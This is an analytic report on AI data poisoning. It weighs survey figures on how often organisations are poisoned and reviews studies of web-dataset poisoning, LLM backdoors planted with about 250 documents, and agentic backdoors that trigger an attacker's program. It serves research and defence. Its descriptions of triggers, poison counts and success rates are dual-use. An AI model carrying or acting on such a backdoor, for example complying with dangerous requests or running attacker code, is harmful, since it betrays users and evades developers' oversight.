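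An organization's experience of attacks predicted how many protective measures it had (p = 0.012), as did the estimated likelihood of an attack (p = 0.013) and the organization's progress in deploying AI (p = 0.004). The number of employees made no detectable difference (p = 0.87).

The published coefficients look like those of a probit model, a common type of ordinal regression. If so, people who gave the highest likelihood estimate worked at organizations with about 1.5 more of the seven measures than people who gave the lowest, other things being equal. This suggests that the likelihood estimates are somewhat related to what organizations do.

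Cause and effect are less clear. An attack may persuade a company to add protection, but a company that tests its security will also discover attacks that others miss. A respondent whose employer has an incident response plan may think attacks likely because the plan keeps them in mind.

### Do companies that fear poisoning spend money on it?

These results are weak evidence about protection against poisoning in particular, because the questionnaire asked about general measures, such as documentation, guidelines, fail-safe plans and security testing. Each measure counted the same, so a company with written guidelines and good documentation would score higher than one that only tested its models thoroughly.

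Grosse and colleagues also don't report whether people who rated poisoning high worked at organizations with more measures. Their closest evidence is that people who had studied adversarial machine learning rated poisoning higher and reported an average of 3.45 measures, against 2.72 for everyone else. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, but the appendix gives 0.05, which matches the published test statistic. Training could explain both the higher ratings and the extra measures, so this isn't good evidence that fear of poisoning leads companies to act.

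The Microsoft interviews show that an organization can rank poisoning first and do little about it. At least four of the ten that chose poisoning weren't ready to assign staff to the problem, and only three of all 28 organizations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they were already securing their machine-learning systems. The paper doesn't give budgets or break down these answers by which attack each organization ranked first.

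Low spending wouldn't prove that the fear was insincere. A company should spend where the money reduces risk the most, and that may not be on the attack that would hurt it most. In the invented example, the company would be right not to buy a $20,000-a-year defense against poisoning, even though poisoning is the worst thing that could happen to it. Other companies may spend little because they doubt the available defenses work.

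To judge whether a company spends too little, researchers would need to estimate its losses from attacks and find out how often anyone poisons a model. Grosse and colleagues call for research on the losses, broken down by type of attack and application.

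## How many organizations say they have been poisoned, and can the figures be believed?

In the 139-person survey by Grosse and colleagues, two people (1.4%) had experienced something the researchers classified as data poisoning. In a 2025 survey for IO, a company that sells compliance software, 26% of UK and US organizations reported poisoning in the previous year. IO's figure is almost certainly far too high, and the best evidence of this is other answers in the same survey. The 1.4% figure is more believable, though it counts only attacks that people noticed.

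| | 139-person survey | IO survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Mostly people who build or study machine-learning systems | 3,001 people who work in information security |
| Period | Any time in the past | The last 12 months |
| How they reported an incident | Said whether anyone had circumvented their AI, then described what happened | Picked types of incident that their business had experienced |
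| Result | 17.3% reported a circumvention and 1.4% described poisoning | 26% reported poisoning |

### What 24 practitioners described

Grosse and colleagues asked whether people had already experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, and 24 said yes. Seven of them had experienced one and eight had experienced more than four, so the 24 had experienced at least 70 in total. The researchers then asked for a short description.

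| What the person described | People |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| A conventional attack, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

In one of the two poisoning cases, labeling staff stalled or sabotaged work they feared would replace them. The person who reported the other case wrote only of "ML systems being retrained to provide false outputs", without saying who retrained them or why. With two cases among 139 people, the 95% Wilson interval for the share is about 0.4% to 5%. If both cases came from industry, leaving out the 35 academics raises the share to 1.9%.

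Fifteen of the 24 descriptions were clear enough to classify, and only five of those were about attacks on machine learning. Even five may be too many, because two of the three people who described evasion were talking about self-driving cars that misread images, and they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two, three of the 15 were probably attacks. Most of these respondents knew machine learning well, yet when they said that someone had circumvented their AI, they usually meant something other than an attack on machine learning.

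A few more possible cases turned up later in the questionnaire, when three people explained their rating of poisoning by saying they had already encountered it. The examples in the paper are not very alarming. One person had seen poisoning in a penetration test, an attack that a company orders on itself to find weaknesses. Another described the malware detector with the badly configured filter, which wasn't an attack.

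### IO's one in four

The market research firm Censuswide ran IO's survey between July 23 and August 7, 2025. IO (2025) announced the results in a press release headed "One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning". The full results are in *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), which IO commissioned from a technology journalist. According to the report, Censuswide asked 2,000 people in the UK and 1,001 in the US which types of security incident "has your business experienced in the last 12 months, if any?"

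About 780 people chose data poisoning. With a sample this large, the margin of error from chance alone is only about 1.6 percentage points either way, but a large sample doesn't help if many people misunderstand the question or answer carelessly. IO doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition to compare this result with.

Trade publications repeated the figure as though it measured actual attacks. SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025) reported that 26% of organizations had experienced poisoning, "indicating a higher prevalence than previously thought".

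### Why people might report poisoning that didn't happen

Choosing an item from a list takes much less thought than describing an event. If Grosse and colleagues had asked only their yes-or-no question, a careless reader could have reported that 17.3% of practitioners had suffered attacks on their AI. The descriptions brought the figure for poisoning down to 1.4%. IO's published results include no descriptions of the poisoning incidents, so nobody outside the project can check the answers of the 780 people who chose poisoning in the same way.

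Respondents may also have had different events in mind. The press release defines poisoning quite well, as hackers corrupting the data that trains an AI system, but Muncaster prints no definition beside the question. Someone who saw only the term "AI data poisoning" might have thought of a chatbot that repeated false information, or of a hacker changing records in an ordinary database. Another question in the survey listed data poisoning among "AI-driven threats", along with deepfakes and AI-generated phishing, which could easily suggest an attack carried out with AI rather than on it.

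Many respondents probably did not work closely with training data. A security manager at a retailer would normally learn that a sales forecasting model had been poisoned only if the people who built it noticed and reported it. Managers hear about incidents in several teams, so some may have known of attacks that an individual data scientist would have missed. But they would be relying on someone else's diagnosis, and some may have counted a rumor or a supplier's problem.

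IO also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its software helps companies comply with ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI that its chief executive recommends in the press release. This doesn't suggest that anyone invented the answers, and Censuswide follows the Market Research Society's code of conduct. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of poisoning for the headline. More respondents reported data breaches (31%), phishing (30%), malware (29%) and cloud breaches (27%), but those would have been less newsworthy.

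Academic researchers can also have an interest in reporting high figures. Grosse and colleagues study attacks on machine learning, and a high count would have made their field look more urgent. But they reported only two cases of poisoning and acknowledged that one was vague, which makes their figure easier to trust.

Part of the gap could be real. IO ran its survey about three years after the first results of the 139-person survey appeared, and companies had adopted AI quickly in the meantime. Muncaster links poisoning to the trend for building in-house systems on language models. But the older survey asked about people's whole experience, while IO asked about one year. For the whole gap to be real, poisoning would have had to go from something about one practitioner in 70 had ever encountered to something that happens to one organization in four every year.

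### Other answers that are hard to believe

The survey's results on fines give the clearest reason for doubt. Respondents were asked how much their business had paid in fines for data breaches or violations of data protection rules in the last 12 months, and 71% named an amount. For 30% it was more than £250,000. Even if all 1,001 American respondents reported a fine, at least 1,100 of the 2,000 in the UK must have reported one too. If these answers were accurate, regulators fined more than half of the British businesses in the sample in one year.

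The previous year's answers are even stranger. In Muncaster's comparison, the share of organizations without a fine rose from 0% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, which would mean that every business in the 2024 survey had been fined. Perhaps the 2024 questionnaire didn't offer "no fine" as an answer. Other results also rose implausibly. The share of respondents who called "tech sprawl" (having too many separate systems) a challenge went from 1% to 35%, and the share who reported authentication breaches went from 2% to 20%. The format of the questions had probably changed.

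Answers within the 2025 survey don't fit together well either. Only 20% of respondents said their organization had lost no data over the past year, which implies that about 80% had. Yet only 31% reported a data breach in that period. Some may have reported a loss of data as phishing or malware instead, but that would mean they used the categories loosely.

More respondents reported poisoning (26%) than ransomware (19%), even though ransomware is much easier to notice. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment, while poisoning may show up only as a model that performs slightly worse than expected.

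### How a rare event can produce a high figure

A simple formula shows how much false reports matter:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The true share is the proportion of organizations that suffered poisoning. Sensitivity is the chance that one of these organizations reports it. Specificity is the chance that an organization that suffered no poisoning reports none, so 1 minus specificity is the rate of false reports among such organizations.

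Suppose the true share is 2%, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 75%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Among 1,000 organizations, 20 would have been poisoned, and ten of those would report it. Of the other 980, a quarter (245) would report poisoning by mistake. In total, 255 organizations (25.5%) would report poisoning, almost exactly IO's figure, but only ten of those reports (about 4%) would be correct.

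False reports have such a large effect because nearly all the organizations in the example were not poisoned and so could falsely report that they were. Doubling the number of real victims to 40 would raise the reported share only from 25.5% to 26%.

The formula can also be turned around to estimate the true share from the reported one:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

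The next table applies this to IO's 26%, keeping the assumption that half of all victims report the attack.

| Assumed specificity | Implied true share | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 100% |
| 95% | 47% | 90% |
| 90% | 40% | 77% |
| 80% | 20% | 38% |
| 75% | 4% | 8% |
| 74% | 0% | 0% |

The same survey result could therefore occur if half of all organizations had been poisoned or if none had. Near the bottom of the table, changing the specificity by five percentage points changes the estimate fivefold.

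The answers about fines suggest a rate of false reports even higher than one organization in four. Suppose, very generously, that half of the reported fines were real. Then 35.5% of organizations would have paid a fine, and another 35.5% would have reported one that didn't exist. The second group would be 55% of the organizations without a fine, so specificity on that question would be only 45%. People may have answered the question about incidents more carefully, but a specificity of about 75% is plausible.

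### Why the true number could be higher than two in 139

The count from the 139-person survey could be too low for several reasons. Nine people reported a circumvention but gave no usable description. If all nine had experienced poisoning, the share would rise to 7.9%. The eight people who had encountered more than four circumventions may have described only one. One person Grosse and colleagues contacted refused to take part for confidentiality reasons, and people who know about a serious attack are probably more likely than others to refuse.

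Victims also have to notice the attack. In the 271-person survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to estimate their chance of noticing an attack on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50, and the middle half lay between about 25 and 75. The researchers dropped the question because they decided the answers contained too little information to analyze. People picking numbers completely at random would have produced about the same average and middle range, although the researchers compare the answers to a normal distribution (a bell curve).

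They also had to drop a question about how easily people could assess the quality of their training data. Together, the two questions might have shown how many teams would spot poisoned records before or after training. The answers suggest that practitioners have little idea how good they are at noticing attacks, though they don't prove that practitioners are bad at it. This uncertainty is understandable if they have never knowingly dealt with an attack.

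ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found that 71% of organizations had not run an exercise in responding to an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). A team that hasn't rehearsed is less likely to have decided who should check the training data for tampering when a model behaves oddly. In IO's survey, however, 86% of respondents felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning.

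If the descriptions in the 139-person survey removed all the false reports, the true share can be roughly estimated by dividing the reported share by sensitivity. The true share would be about 3% if half of the victims had noticed the attack and described it, and about 14% if only one in ten had. It would reach 26% if about one in 18 had.

That is possible for an attack designed to stay hidden. But hidden attacks can't explain IO's result, because people can only report attacks they know about or suspect. If a quarter of organizations were noticing poisoning every year, practitioners who work directly with models should often be noticing it too. Undetected attacks are a reason to think the true share is above 1.4%, but they don't make the 26% more believable.

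### What incident collections contain

Several organizations collect reports of AI going wrong, and these collections don't depend on what survey respondents remember. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of them, of which seven are relevant here. The numbers of entries have been updated to July 2026. The last column is an assessment based on where each collection gets its entries.

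| Collection | Entries | Main sources | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Media and research papers | Attacks that never become public |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Registered users | Attacks on a company's private models |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Registered users | Attacks on a company's private models |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Over 1,500 | Media and research papers | Attacks that never become public |
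| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Media and research papers | Attacks that never become public |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Anonymous reports | Victims the researchers didn't reach |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Media and research papers | Attacks that nobody wrote up |

Readers can learn almost nothing about poisoning from the large totals. Bieringer and colleagues don't break them down by type of attack, and most of the collections include events without any attacker, such as a biased hiring tool. Some also include flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them. The OECD's monitor is more than 500 times the size of the anonymous collection, mainly because journalists write a lot about AI.

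Huwyler's sorting of 133 entries in the AI Incident Database gives a better indication. At most nine of them (under 7%) could have been poisoning. This is a share of reported incidents, so estimating the share of organizations poisoned would require knowing how many organizations could have suffered an attack and what fraction of attacks reach the database.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built the anonymous collection in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* from earlier reports and incidents they gathered themselves. They wanted to study what attackers were after and how companies could have stopped them, but public reports left out essential facts about the companies and their AI systems. Many of the 32 incidents came from failures to follow established security and privacy practices, so some victims needed ordinary precautions more than a special defense for machine learning.

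Even if all 32 incidents had been poisoning, IO's respondents would still have reported about 24 times as many poisoned organizations from a single year. The 32 incidents obviously undercount attacks on AI worldwide, but if poisoning were as common as IO's figure suggests, researchers who looked for incidents and offered anonymity should have found them more easily.

Collections also differ in what they count as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues propose counting an attack only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of legal rights. Under this definition, a company that finds poisoned emails in its training data and deletes them before retraining its spam filter has suffered an attempt but no incident. A survey respondent there could still reasonably report poisoning.

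The label "poisoning" is loose here too. In their examples of attacks that affect real systems, Bieringer and colleagues include "search engine poisoning" and the poisoning of large language models. The first means manipulating what a search engine shows, which doesn't necessarily involve changing how a model learns. Their source for the second is a research paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, but showing that an attack is practical doesn't establish that anyone has been a victim of it.

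### Where would anyone report it?

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the company does, and many software companies publish a policy on how to report one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined whether AI vendors do the same. Of 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for such reports and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, the earliest in 2018.

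Policies that do cover AI mostly focus on technical attacks. Among vendors that took a position, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (a form of model stealing) and 80% accepted reports of adversarial examples, but only 45% accepted reports of harmful output and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations. This makes poisoning harder to detect because outsiders normally see only the symptoms. A user who notices that a chatbot recommends the same dubious product in every answer can't tell whether someone poisoned its training data. Many vendors would treat the report as a complaint about bad output and not investigate further.

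Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with published research and with 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors, drawn from 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024. Vendors and academics concentrated on technical weaknesses, whereas most of the public incidents involved content, such as harmful or false output. This could mean that technical attacks such as poisoning are rare in practice, or that people record what they can see. Tay, for example, made the news for its offensive messages, and whether users had poisoned it was a secondary question.

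The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers kept only incidents that involve AI vendors. This left out companies that build models for their own use, such as the owner of the spam filter. These companies are among the least likely to make the news when a model fails, since the damage may be only some missing emails.

Companies may not want to share the details of an attack even when they recognize one. Bieringer and colleagues developed a standard form for reporting AI security incidents and asked practitioners to comment on it. Early reviewers found it bureaucratic and pointed out that a company might not have some of the requested information or might not want outsiders to see it. The form covers, for instance, who had access to the data and which defenses had failed. A researcher would need these details to confirm a case of poisoning.

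People can also read the same incident differently. When three of the researchers used the form to describe five incidents, the overlap between their answers averaged 0.71, where 1 means identical. They disagreed most about the harm and about whether other systems were open to the same attack. When ChatGPT filled in the form, its overlap with the human answers was only about 0.55, so automatically sorting thousands of news reports is unlikely to produce a reliable count of poisoning.

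Bieringer and colleagues expect incident collections to rely less on the media once laws require companies to report. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted their form as the basis for a reporting standard, and the EU's AI Act already requires some providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Those rules should reveal more about attacks on the largest models, but they won't reveal much about a medium-sized company whose fraud detector has learned from tampered records. Such a company doesn't provide general-purpose models and may never find out what went wrong.

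## How many companies could an outsider poison?

About 7% of the practitioners in the 271-person survey said third parties could access their training data. Almost half fine-tuned a model someone else had built, which gives an attacker an indirect way to poison their model. Respondents with several AI projects picked one to describe, so these figures are shares of projects and only approximate shares of companies.

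Grosse and colleagues recruited 271 participants between April 21 and July 6, 2023, through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI practitioners, and 201 of them answered every question. Of the participants, 77% worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America, about half had models in production, and 14% worked in cybersecurity. The researchers didn't share the questionnaire with people who said they only used tools such as ChatGPT, so the results describe teams that work directly with models or data.

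### Direct access to training data is rare

Training data was closed to outsiders for 71.6% of participants and open to them for 6.6%. Most of the other 22% seem to have skipped the question. Without them, the share whose training data was open to outsiders is about 8%.

"Closed" is used fairly loosely here. The questionnaire offered both "under access control" and "not accessible at all", and the 71.6% probably includes both answers, because too few people are left over for the first to be a separate group. Grosse and colleagues also count clients as part of the company when they define levels of access. Clients or other people with permission, like the partner company's employees who sabotaged labels in the 139-person survey, may therefore be able to reach some of the closed data.

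Only 4.7% of participants, about 13 people, gave third parties all the access that a backdoor attack needs. Many more gave them the kind of access that other attacks need.

| Attack | What the outsider must be able to reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the deployed model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, without access to the model itself | The deployed model's inputs | 34.6% |
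| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

Outsiders had the access needed for evasion about five times as often as the access needed for poisoning. Yet practitioners in both the Microsoft interviews and the 139-person survey ranked poisoning above evasion as a concern. This is evidence against treating the concern ranking as a ranking of exposure. It doesn't prove that people worry most about the attack they are least exposed to, because the access figures and the concern rankings come from different samples.

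The greater concern among people who have studied these attacks doesn't seem to come from having more exposed systems either. In the 271-person survey, experience in AI security had no significant correlation with access to training data or with how much of it came from public sources. This is weak evidence that there is no link, because only about 18 people had open training data and the researchers used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.0009) to allow for 56 comparisons.

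### Closed databases with public contents

Training data that outsiders can't access may still come from the internet, where an attacker could tamper with the source. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what share of the training data came from public sources, and reported the answers from respondents whose data was closed to outsiders.

| Training data from public sources | Share of participants with closed data |
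|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
| 25–50% | 5% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
| Over 75% | 10% |

The remaining 10.7% presumably answered "less than 1%" or "I don't know". About 42% of the group took at least 1% of their training data from public sources, and 17% took more than half.

The group is probably smaller than the 194 people who make up the 71.6%. If it included all of them, the 47.1% who used no public training data would be about 91 people, but only about 82 people in the whole survey used none. All the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of people if the group had 121 members, so it probably consists of those who chose "not accessible at all". This means that even among the people with the most tightly closed data, about 51 out of 121 got some of it from places that outsiders may be able to change.

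The other indirect route is through a third-party model. In the whole sample, 48.1% fine-tuned such models, and only 24.3% said they used none. If an attacker poisons the original model, every company that builds on it may inherit the problem, however well it protects its own data.

### Researchers assume more access than attackers have

Many published attacks need a large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues compared their results with the papers reviewed in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and one other paper on poisoning.

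| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Participants with this much public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of participants didn't answer. The last two percentages are estimates, because the answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers. No option covered values between 15% and 25%, so someone with 20% public data had to pick the wrong range, answer "I don't know" or skip the question. The evidence that the middle range is the rarest in practice is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

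Comparing the rows one by one also understates how many companies meet the papers' assumptions, because an attack that alters 10% of the training data could also work on a company that gets 60% of its data from public sources. Of the participants, 28.6% either had at least 10% public data or didn't know how much they had. The rest had less than 10% or didn't answer.

But this assumes that one attacker controls all of a company's public data, which is hardly ever true. Suppose a company trains a model entirely on a million public web pages and an attacker owns 100 of them. The attacker controls 0.01% of the data, even though the public share is 100%. The public share is an upper limit on how much someone could alter through public sources, and the real figure will usually be far lower.

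The limit doesn't cover every kind of outside influence, though. The owner of the spam filter could truthfully answer that nobody outside has access to the training data and that none of it comes from public sources, because the junk mail that poisons it arrives in private mailboxes. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger than they measured.

They conclude that researchers overestimate what attackers can do and should study attacks that alter less than 10% of the data. This would show that poisoning is impractical only if attackers needed to alter 10% or more, and some attacks need far less.

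### Sixty dollars' worth of web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated what it would cost an outsider to change data that many people train on. They looked at ten large image datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of the domain names have expired, so anyone can buy them and put up different images.

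For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Researchers trained a model on a copy of the dataset with 1,000 images (0.00025%) replaced, and got it to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They picked the images to replace from domains costing up to $1,000 in total, so a working attack may cost more than $60.

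People were also still downloading the datasets. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned the datasets this way and found none.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in the copies that model developers use, by making the edits shortly before Wikipedia takes the copy. They made no edits themselves and based the estimate on how quickly editors had reversed past changes. They expect that bans and limits on editing, which the estimate ignores, would keep an attacker from reaching 6.5%. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles, and an attacker may need only a few hundred.

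Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of their images, which let users reject any image that has changed. But websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, so a strict check would have thrown out most of the usable data. Three datasets published after the researchers first released their findings had no fingerprints.

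### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Larger models got more training data, as they normally do. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models with each combination of settings.

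The planted behavior was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the input. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The next table shows what share of each model's training data that is, and how many documents an attacker would need if the attack required 0.1% of the data, as in earlier experiments.

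| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

An attack that needs to poison a fixed share of the training data gets harder as models grow and train on more data, because the attacker has to produce more documents. The extra data doesn't protect a model if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents. It may even help the attacker, since a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up the poisoned pages.

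The results are stronger evidence against a fixed share of the training data than for a fixed number of documents. At every model size, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, so the minimum could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. A fixed share would have required about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

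Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which matters more to most companies. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to switch to German after a trigger. In all three cases, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.09% of the largest. In other fine-tuning tests, the trigger made models comply with dangerous requests they would otherwise have refused.

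A company in the "under 10%" row of the earlier table could be safe from most of the published attacks and still be open to this one. If a company fine-tunes a model on 20,000 examples and takes 5% of them, or 1,000, from public sources, an attack that alters 10% of the data is impossible through those sources alone, because it needs 2,000 examples. An attack that needs 90 examples requires less than a tenth of the public ones.

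In a small dataset, 250 poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data and may be easier to notice. At least 23% of the participants in the 271-person survey trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. If 250 poisoned examples were added to 1,000 clean ones, they would make up a fifth of the data. Many of these companies also train much simpler models on tables of numbers, and a count measured on language models may not apply to them.

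### Does the result hold for more dangerous behavior?

Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also say they didn't show a complete attack, because developers train a model further before releasing it. When they simulated that training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor that made the models switch to German almost disappeared in one model and worked less than 30% of the time in another. This was a fairly easy test for the defender, because the extra training directly contradicted the planted behavior, and a real developer wouldn't know what that behavior was.

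A year later, some of the same researchers tested a much more harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data so that a trigger would make the agent run an attacker's program. The backdoor survived the later training, which was clean and followed the usual stages.

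The attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts. The rate was 51.9% in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rate was only 10.5% even in the largest model.

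These results make poisoning look more dangerous but don't show that 250 documents are enough to cause serious harm. The poisoned data came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoning as little as 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the 250-document attack. The largest model's success rate was still above zero. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make such behavior possible, but not reliable. All three models were trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset.

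*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the amount of clean data can matter after all. In its fine-tuning experiments, models were supposed to learn to answer Michael in German without using German for other prompts. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. In a further test with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor. With 1,500, the highest success rate stayed between 42% and 62% as the clean data increased to 400,000 examples. A fixed number of poisoned examples thus seems to work regardless of dataset size when the attacker has more than enough, but near the minimum a larger dataset offers some protection.

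Larger models don't seem to be safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that the larger ones learned harmful behavior from poisoned fine-tuning data more easily. This agrees with the results for agents, although many leading models have well over 72 billion parameters.

### When percentages still matter

All of these attacks plant a specific behavior. An attacker who just wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem, because the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

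Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows twentyfold, ε falls to a twentieth of its original value. With a = 1, Δ would fall by the same factor.

The spam filter is similar because its word scores depend on the shares of junk and legitimate emails that contain each word. In the earlier example with 1,000 emails of each kind, 20 junk emails were enough to give a supplier's name a high score. With 10,000 emails of each kind and the name in 100 legitimate ones, the attacker would need about 200 junk emails for the same effect.

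Respondents in the 139-person survey gave their highest concern rating to general poisoning, the kind that makes a model perform worse. But the 250-document study is about backdoors. It offers much less support for ranking general poisoning first, because a large and mostly clean dataset still helps defend against it.

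## Do real attackers use the poisoning techniques that researchers publish?

Real attackers rarely use the poisoning techniques that researchers publish, judging by the attempts that have become public. Most people known to have tried to corrupt training data used false reports, junk uploads or mass-produced web pages. The clearest exception is software that artists use to protect their pictures. Rare use of published techniques doesn't mean that poisoning itself is rare. The best-known study of attackers' methods is mostly about evasion rather than poisoning.

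*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a discussion of the surveys. In July 2022, Grosse opened a research seminar in Germany by presenting the first results of the 139-person survey, and some attendees from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The paper developed that point, and several of its authors worked at companies such as Meta and Norton.

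### What attackers would use a gradient for

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. Suppose a phishing detector gives a screenshot a score of 0.9, where 1 means certain phishing, and darkening any one of 5,000 pixels by one shade lowers the score by 0.0001. Darkening them all would lower it by about 0.5, to 0.4, and a person looking at the page would see no difference. An attacker can use the gradient to find which pixels to change and whether to darken or lighten them. To calculate it exactly, the attacker must know the model's internals. Otherwise, the attacker has to estimate it by sending the model many queries or building a copy of it.

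Poisoning with gradients is harder because the attacker alters a training example and has to predict the effect on a model that doesn't exist yet. If L is the error the attacker wants to increase, w the trained model's parameters and x the poisoned example, then:

dL/dx = dL/dw × dw/dx

The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second is how the trained model would change if the example changed, which depends on the rest of the data and on every step of training. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites a 2017 method called back-gradient optimization because it works backward through the training steps. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's data or training method has to do this on a substitute model and hope that the result carries over to the victim's model.

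### The evidence from evasion

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented their paper, they said they "could not find any evidence" of real incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They cite a contrasting forecast from the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022.

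They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the sites that phishers most often imitate. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector was uncertain about most of the rest because they looked unlike anything in its training data.

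Phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On some pages they left the name out or misspelled words such as "password". Spammers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The company sent its analysts only the uncertain cases, so a page that fooled the detector completely wouldn't have been in the sample. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, although gradient-based changes are often too small to see. They acknowledge that the only way to be certain how an attacker made a page would be to ask them.

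The paper's account of Facebook's spam defenses helps explain why gradients may be of little use to attackers. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or hijacked accounts, and the third for unusual behavior. Only the fourth examines content, and it contains most of the neural networks that researchers like to attack. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer stopped them, so they have no clear output from which to estimate a gradient.

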